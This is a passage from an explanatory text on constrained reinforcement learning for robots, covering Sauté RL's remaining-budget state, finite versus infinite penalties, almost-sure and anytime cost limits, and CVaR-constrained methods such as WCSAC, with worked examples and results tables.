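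For the quadruped, five trials without a fall give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that a training session includes a fall. Counting the 1,500 episodes separately would give a bound of about 0.2% per episode, but episodes within a trial are not independent. The robot also walked slowly with short steps in the early episodes, so it was probably less likely to fall then than after it had learned to walk faster.

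## Sauté RL: limiting the cost of every episode

The gripper in the two-action example could stop at exactly five scratches only because it counted them. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds such a counter to ordinary reinforcement learning so that a robot can keep the cost of each episode within a limit. "Sauté" stands for "safety augmented", because the method adds the remaining budget to the state.

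### The remaining budget

The remaining budget z starts at d. After each step, the program subtracts the cost and divides by the discount factor:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d .$$

With γ = 1, z is the remaining budget. If the workshop robot has a budget of 10 and scrapes a shelf for four steps, z falls to 6. The policy receives z along with the robot's position and speed, so it can take shorter paths close to the shelves while z is high and keep well away from them when z is low.

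With γ below 1, later costs use up less of the budget, and dividing by γ accounts for this. Working backwards through the updates gives

$$z_t=\frac{1}{\gamma^t}\Big(d-\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k\Big),$$

which is negative exactly when the discounted cost so far exceeds d. Costs are nonnegative, so limiting the episode's total is the same as requiring z to stay at or above zero at every step.

The program also changes the reward. While z is at least 0, the robot receives its usual reward r_t. Once z is negative, it receives −n at every step, where n is a large number. The resulting problem has no constraints, so one can apply any standard algorithm to it. Sootla and colleagues wrote the change as a wrapper around the simulator and used it with five existing algorithms. They trace the idea to control theory, where Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005) tracked a remaining allowance of control effort for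 systems with known equations.

Their main theorem concerns an infinite n. If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected return, that policy also earns the most reward among all policies with

$$P(z_t\ge 0\ \text{for all } t)=1 .$$

Any positive probability of an infinite penalty would make the expected return infinitely bad, so the best policy exceeds the budget with probability zero. Policies that never exceed the budget have the same expected return under the changed reward as under the original, so the same one is best under both.

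### Episode costs in simulation

Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL on two pendulum tasks, a reaching arm and a Safety Gym navigation task, and left the cost undiscounted (γ = 1) in all of them. They trained each policy with five seeds and usually ran 100 test episodes per seed. In pendulum swing-up with a budget of 30, three Sauté algorithms stayed within budget in every test episode, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues describe this result as safety "with probability 1". By the rule of three, 500 episodes without a violation only put the violation probability below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, if the episodes were independent.

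On two other tasks, they reported high percentiles of episode cost as well as the mean, using data from training:

| Method | Arm (budget 10): mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Point robot (budget 20): mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
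| Lagrangian | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Lagrangian, steadier updates | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| CVaR limit, worst 1% | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the Point robot, Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of the unconstrained policy. The constraint on expected cost therefore required no change from that policy, and the CPO and Lagrangian policies drove through the hazard much as it did. If each crossing took about 52 steps, the Lagrangian policy crossed in about 37% of episodes. The Lagrangian algorithms didn't malfunction here, since they met their limit. A limit of 20 on each episode rules out a 52-step crossing, and the Sauté policy almost always avoided the hazard.

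The Sauté policy averaged 2.77 units of reward per episode, 6% less than the Lagrangian policy's 2.96, and took about 19 fewer unsafe steps per episode. This tradeoff is worthwhile if an unsafe step does more harm than losing 0.01 units of reward, about 1/300 of an episode's reward. According to Sootla and colleagues, most Sauté episodes earned as much as Lagrangian ones, but a few very cautious episodes pulled down the average.

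Sauté RL had a smaller advantage on the arm. The better Lagrangian method exceeded the budget by only 9% at the 99th percentile and earned almost the same reward as Sauté RL, although none of the Lagrangian methods had converged.

Sauté policies still occasionally exceeded the cost budget. With the Car robot, the mean cost was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero, so at most 1% of episodes had any cost. Those episodes must have averaged about 22 or more, which is above the budget of about 20. The layout was also easier than in the standard benchmark, because Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard in one place to avoid episodes in which no policy could stay within the budget.

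In the double pendulum task, nothing random happens after the start, yet episode costs under CPO and the Lagrangian method varied widely. The policies pursued reward from some starting positions and safety from others, and the average cost combined both kinds of episode. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the Sauté policy on this task, it left much of its budget unused and earned less reward. Hiding z did little harm in the swing-up task, where every episode started from nearly the same position. The cost accumulated by a given time was then similar in every episode, so z was less useful to the policy.

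Because the budget is the starting value of z, an operator can change it after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 also worked at budgets of 40 and 80. The owner of an ageing robot could therefore lower its budget without retraining.

### A finite penalty

No program can learn from an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues used a finite one, such as n = 200 for the double pendulum. They prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but a policy trained with any finite n may still find it profitable to overspend. With n = 200 and a reward discount factor of 0.99, overspending early in a long run costs about

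$$\frac{200}{1-0.99}=20{,}000$$

units of reward. A shortcut that earns 5 extra units is then worth taking if it leads to overspending less than once in 4,000 runs. Near the end of an episode, the penalty has fewer steps left to add up. With one penalised step left, overspending costs only 200, and the same shortcut pays if it overspends less than once in 40 runs.

Raising n doesn't solve this in practice. Sootla and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100,000 with a budget of 40. At n = 0, a robot that exceeds the budget merely stops receiving reward. At least 95% of test episodes stayed within budget at every setting. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but there were more again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because using such large numbers with rewards below 1 caused numerical problems in training.

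### The smallest budget that is enough

A penalty affects the policy only after the robot has overspent in training. If a designer knows which outcomes are possible, Castellano and colleagues can calculate beforehand how much budget each action requires. Let k*(s, a) be the smallest remaining budget with which the robot can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within its limit. Damage comes in single units, and the minimal budget satisfies

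$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The indicator is 1 if damage can occur on the way from s to s′, and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers the worst outcome the robot could meet, and the minimum assumes it then chooses as safely as it can.

Suppose the workshop robot can be in one of three states: in the corridor, stuck between two shelves, or at the bench, where the run ends.

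- From the corridor, the long way always reaches the bench without damage. The shortcut usually does too, but 5% of the time the robot gets stuck.
- When stuck, the robot can push through, which always does one unit of damage and reaches the bench. It can also wriggle, which frees it without damage 90% of the time and otherwise does one unit of damage and leaves it stuck.

The algorithm starts with zeros and applies the recursion until nothing changes.

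| State and action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, long way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stuck, push | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stuck, wriggle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a budget of 0, the robot has to go the long way. The shortcut itself does no damage, but it can lead to a place where the robot can't be sure of avoiding damage. With a budget of 1, the robot may take the shortcut, but must push if it gets stuck. With a budget of 2, it may try wriggling, but must push if the first attempt does damage.

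The stricter limit can increase average damage. With a limit of 1, a stuck robot always takes one unit of damage. With a limit of 2, it can wriggle once and push only if that fails. One stuck robot in ten would then take two units, which the limit of 1 rules out, but the average would be only 0.1 · 2 = 0.2 units.

The probabilities don't appear in the recursion, so the learner only has to find out which outcomes are possible. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, Castellano and colleagues show that the learner finds all of them with probability at least 1 − δ after trying each action in each state

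$$N\ge\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For this example, with μ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 132 tries are enough. If the rarest outcome had a probability of one in a million, the formula would require about 6.6 million tries. Missing that outcome could also make a dangerous action look free.

### When no policy can comply

If pushing were impossible, the entry for wriggling would become 1 + k*, which has no finite solution, so the algorithm would keep adding 1 every round. A stuck robot would still do only 0.11 units of damage on average, but wriggling could fail any number of times in a row, so no finite limit would hold with probability one.

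Noise has the same effect on many robots. Suppose a disturbance causes a unit of contact with probability at least ε at every step, whatever the robot does. In an episode longer than d steps, the chance of exceeding a whole-number budget d is then at least ε^(d+1), which is above zero. With ε = 0.000001, a budget of 2 and 1,000 independent steps, the robot would exceed the budget about once in six billion runs, and the almost-sure limit would still be infeasible.

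In this situation, the theorem on infinite penalties doesn't apply, because no policy has a finite expected return. An infinite penalty also makes it impossible to distinguish a robot that exceeds the limit once in six billion runs from one that exceeds it half the time. A finite penalty makes that distinction possible, so the approximation that weakens the guarantee also lets the method work on noisy robots. Sootla and colleagues say that normally distributed noise satisfies one of their technical conditions, but such noise has no upper bound and can easily make a limit infeasible.

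An engineer could assume a maximum disturbance, such as the strongest push the robot will receive, but the limit then holds with probability one only if no disturbance ever exceeds that maximum. A chance constraint avoids this assumption by specifying how often the robot may fail.

### Late damage under a discounted limit

Discounting weakens a limit on each episode just as it weakens a limit on the average. If the robot spends nothing, z grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. With d = 10 and γ = 0.99, an unspent budget at step 500 has grown to

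$$\frac{10}{0.99^{500}}\approx 1{,}520$$

units. The robot could do all of that damage at once and comply with the limit.

The workshop robot can incur at most one unit of cost per step, but that hardly helps. If it drives without incurring any cost for 230 steps and then jams against a shelf for the remaining 770, its discounted cost is about 9.9. It could do this in every run and still satisfy the discounted limit with probability one. Sootla and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by setting γ = 1 for the cost and keeping the discount factor for the reward below 1.

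### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits on the running total cost that must hold at every moment of an episode, with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the final total. It is stricter when costs can be negative, for example when a vehicle refuels. A car with a 50-litre tank can't burn 60 litres and then take on 30, even though its net consumption would be only 30 litres.

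McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy needs no memory beyond the running total and never has to randomise. But finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. It is NP-hard because these problems include the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit.

Suppose the gripper sees castings one at a time, each with its own value and amount of damage, and takes or leaves each one. Choosing the most valuable set within the damage limit is a knapsack problem, even though there are only two actions and nothing is random. An expected budget makes the choice easier because the gripper can take the last casting with probability 0.3 and fill the average budget exactly. A limit on every episode rules this out because any episode in which the gripper took that casting would exceed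 the limit. With two limits, for example on scratches and motor heat, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, which counting damage in whole units avoids. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25, the remaining budget has only 26 permitted values. Finely measured costs, such as impact energies, cause the difficulty because they can add up to a huge number of different totals.

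McMahan and Zhu therefore round costs down to multiples of a small unit, which lets the policy overspend slightly. Their exact method took around a minute on problems with 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in about two seconds with at most 10% overspending. Lowering the budget in advance by the possible excess restores the strict limit but can greatly reduce the reward. For example, lowering a budget from 10 to 9.9 rules out a job with a cost of 10, even if it is the only useful one.

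### A budget of zero

With a budget of zero, the expected limit and the almost-sure limit are the same, so a Lagrangian method could in theory enforce either. But Lagrangian theory usually assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible here because no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

Suppose that a robot chooses a speed x, earns x and has an expected contact cost of x². A Lagrangian method with weight λ maximises x − λx², which gives

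$$x=\frac{1}{2\lambda},\qquad \text{expected cost}=\frac{1}{4\lambda^2}.$$

A budget of 0.01 requires a weight of λ = 5, and a budget of 0.0001 requires λ = 50. At a budget of zero, no finite weight is large enough. In problems with finitely many states and actions, a finite weight can be enough, but the designer doesn't know how large it has to be.

With a budget of zero, the usual update also can't lower λ, because the cost is never negative. Every accident in training therefore increases λ permanently, and the robot may end up hardly moving.

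Sauté RL doesn't need slack. With d = 0, z stays at zero until the first cost and is negative afterwards, so the robot loses its reward from then on. But the published code would need a small change, because it divides each cost by the budget.

### Limits on the worst episodes

The three Car policies share a mean cost of 25, but a limit on CVaR, the mean cost of the worst episodes, can tell them apart. Over the worst 10% of episodes, the steady policy still averages 25. The policy that spends 50 steps in a hazard in half of its episodes averages 50. The policy that spends 1,000 steps there in one episode out of 40 averages 250, because those episodes make up a quarter of its worst 10%. A CVaR limit of 25 would accept only the steady policy of the three, but it would still allow a policy to spend 1,000 steps in a hazard once in 400 episodes.

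Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, train policies under such a limit. Their learner has a critic that estimates both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of future cost. It treats the cost as normally distributed and calculates

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\mu+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma ,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For the worst 10%, this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. This estimate takes the place of the mean in an ordinary Lagrangian update.

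Sauté RL tested its method on a Point robot that had to reach a goal near a fixed hazard, with a cost budget of 15. Each row comes from 300 test runs over three seeds.

| Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
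| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The Lagrangian method reduced the mean cost from 21.7 to 14.3, which met the budget, but the mean cost of its worst 10% of runs rose to 141.8, two and a half times the figure without a constraint. Those 30 runs contributed about 14.2 of the overall mean of 14.3. Four runs in which the robot stayed in the hazard for 1,000 steps would account for most of this, and all four could have come from one seed. Even so, a real learner with a budget on average cost produced a policy close to the third Car policy.

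When the limit applied to the worst 10% of runs, WCSAC kept their average to 14.3. Its return was 0.70 lower than the Lagrangian method's, which is equivalent to three or four extra steps per run because the reward subtracts 0.2 per step. A robot owner would probably accept that delay to avoid runs with hundreds of unsafe steps.

The normal approximation can fail when most runs are harmless and a few are terrible. The third Car policy has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 156. For the worst 10%, the approximation gives 299, which is safely above the true value of 250. For the worst 2.5%, it gives 390, but the true value is 1,000.

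*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a toy game whose cost distribution has two peaks. With a limit on the cost of the worst 10% of episodes, the version that assumed a normal distribution exceeded its budget, while a version that learned the percentiles of the cost directly stayed within it. In both versions, the return fell as the limit covered a smaller fraction of episodes.

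### Why the tail takes many episodes to estimate

Suppose someone tests the third Car policy for 40 episodes and averages the costs of the worst four. There is a 36% chance that no disaster occurs and the estimate is 0. There is a 37% chance that one disaster occurs and the estimate is 250, the correct value. Otherwise, the estimate is 500 or more. A test of 4,000 episodes would contain about 100 disasters, and its estimate would typically be within 25 of the true value. At 20 seconds per episode, that test would take 22 hours. If disasters occurred once in 1,000 episodes, the same relative precision would require about 100,000 episodes.

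Learning adds to the difficulty because the policy keeps changing. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that methods that directly estimate how each policy change affects CVaR often need extensive test runs, so it also learns a distribution of returns. A learned distribution reuses information from all episodes, but it can be wrong about the rare ones. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC sets its penalty from the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the robot violates the limit. The 2026 method instead bases the penalty on the costs the robot incurs.

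A risk-averse learner can also explore too conservatively, so *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second policy to WCSAC to explore uncertain states that might offer high rewards. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with reward penalties and a larger state. In most of its simulated tasks, its method earned higher rewards than WCSAC at similar costs, although the comparison used a nearly risk-neutral setting.

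### Counting damage on a real robot

The experiments with Sauté RL and WCSAC all took place in simulation, where the simulator can compute the cost of every step. Neither method makes the training itself safe. Sootla and colleagues say that Sauté RL does not address violations during training, so a robot trained this way on hardware would have to exceed its budget repeatedly to learn from the penalty.

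A finished policy needs sensors that measure the cost while the robot runs. This is feasible for motor heat or energy, which rise gradually and leave time to react. But the counter gives no warning of a fall, because z stays at its starting value until the robot hits the ground.

Sensors can also miss contacts. If a robot detects each contact step with probability 90% and stops touching things when its count reaches 10, it will have made about 11 contact steps on average. It could miss any number in a row, so no limit on the true total holds with probability one. Stopping at a count of 7 would keep the true total at 10 or below about 98.7% of the time, if the robot can stop at once and the sensor's misses are independent.
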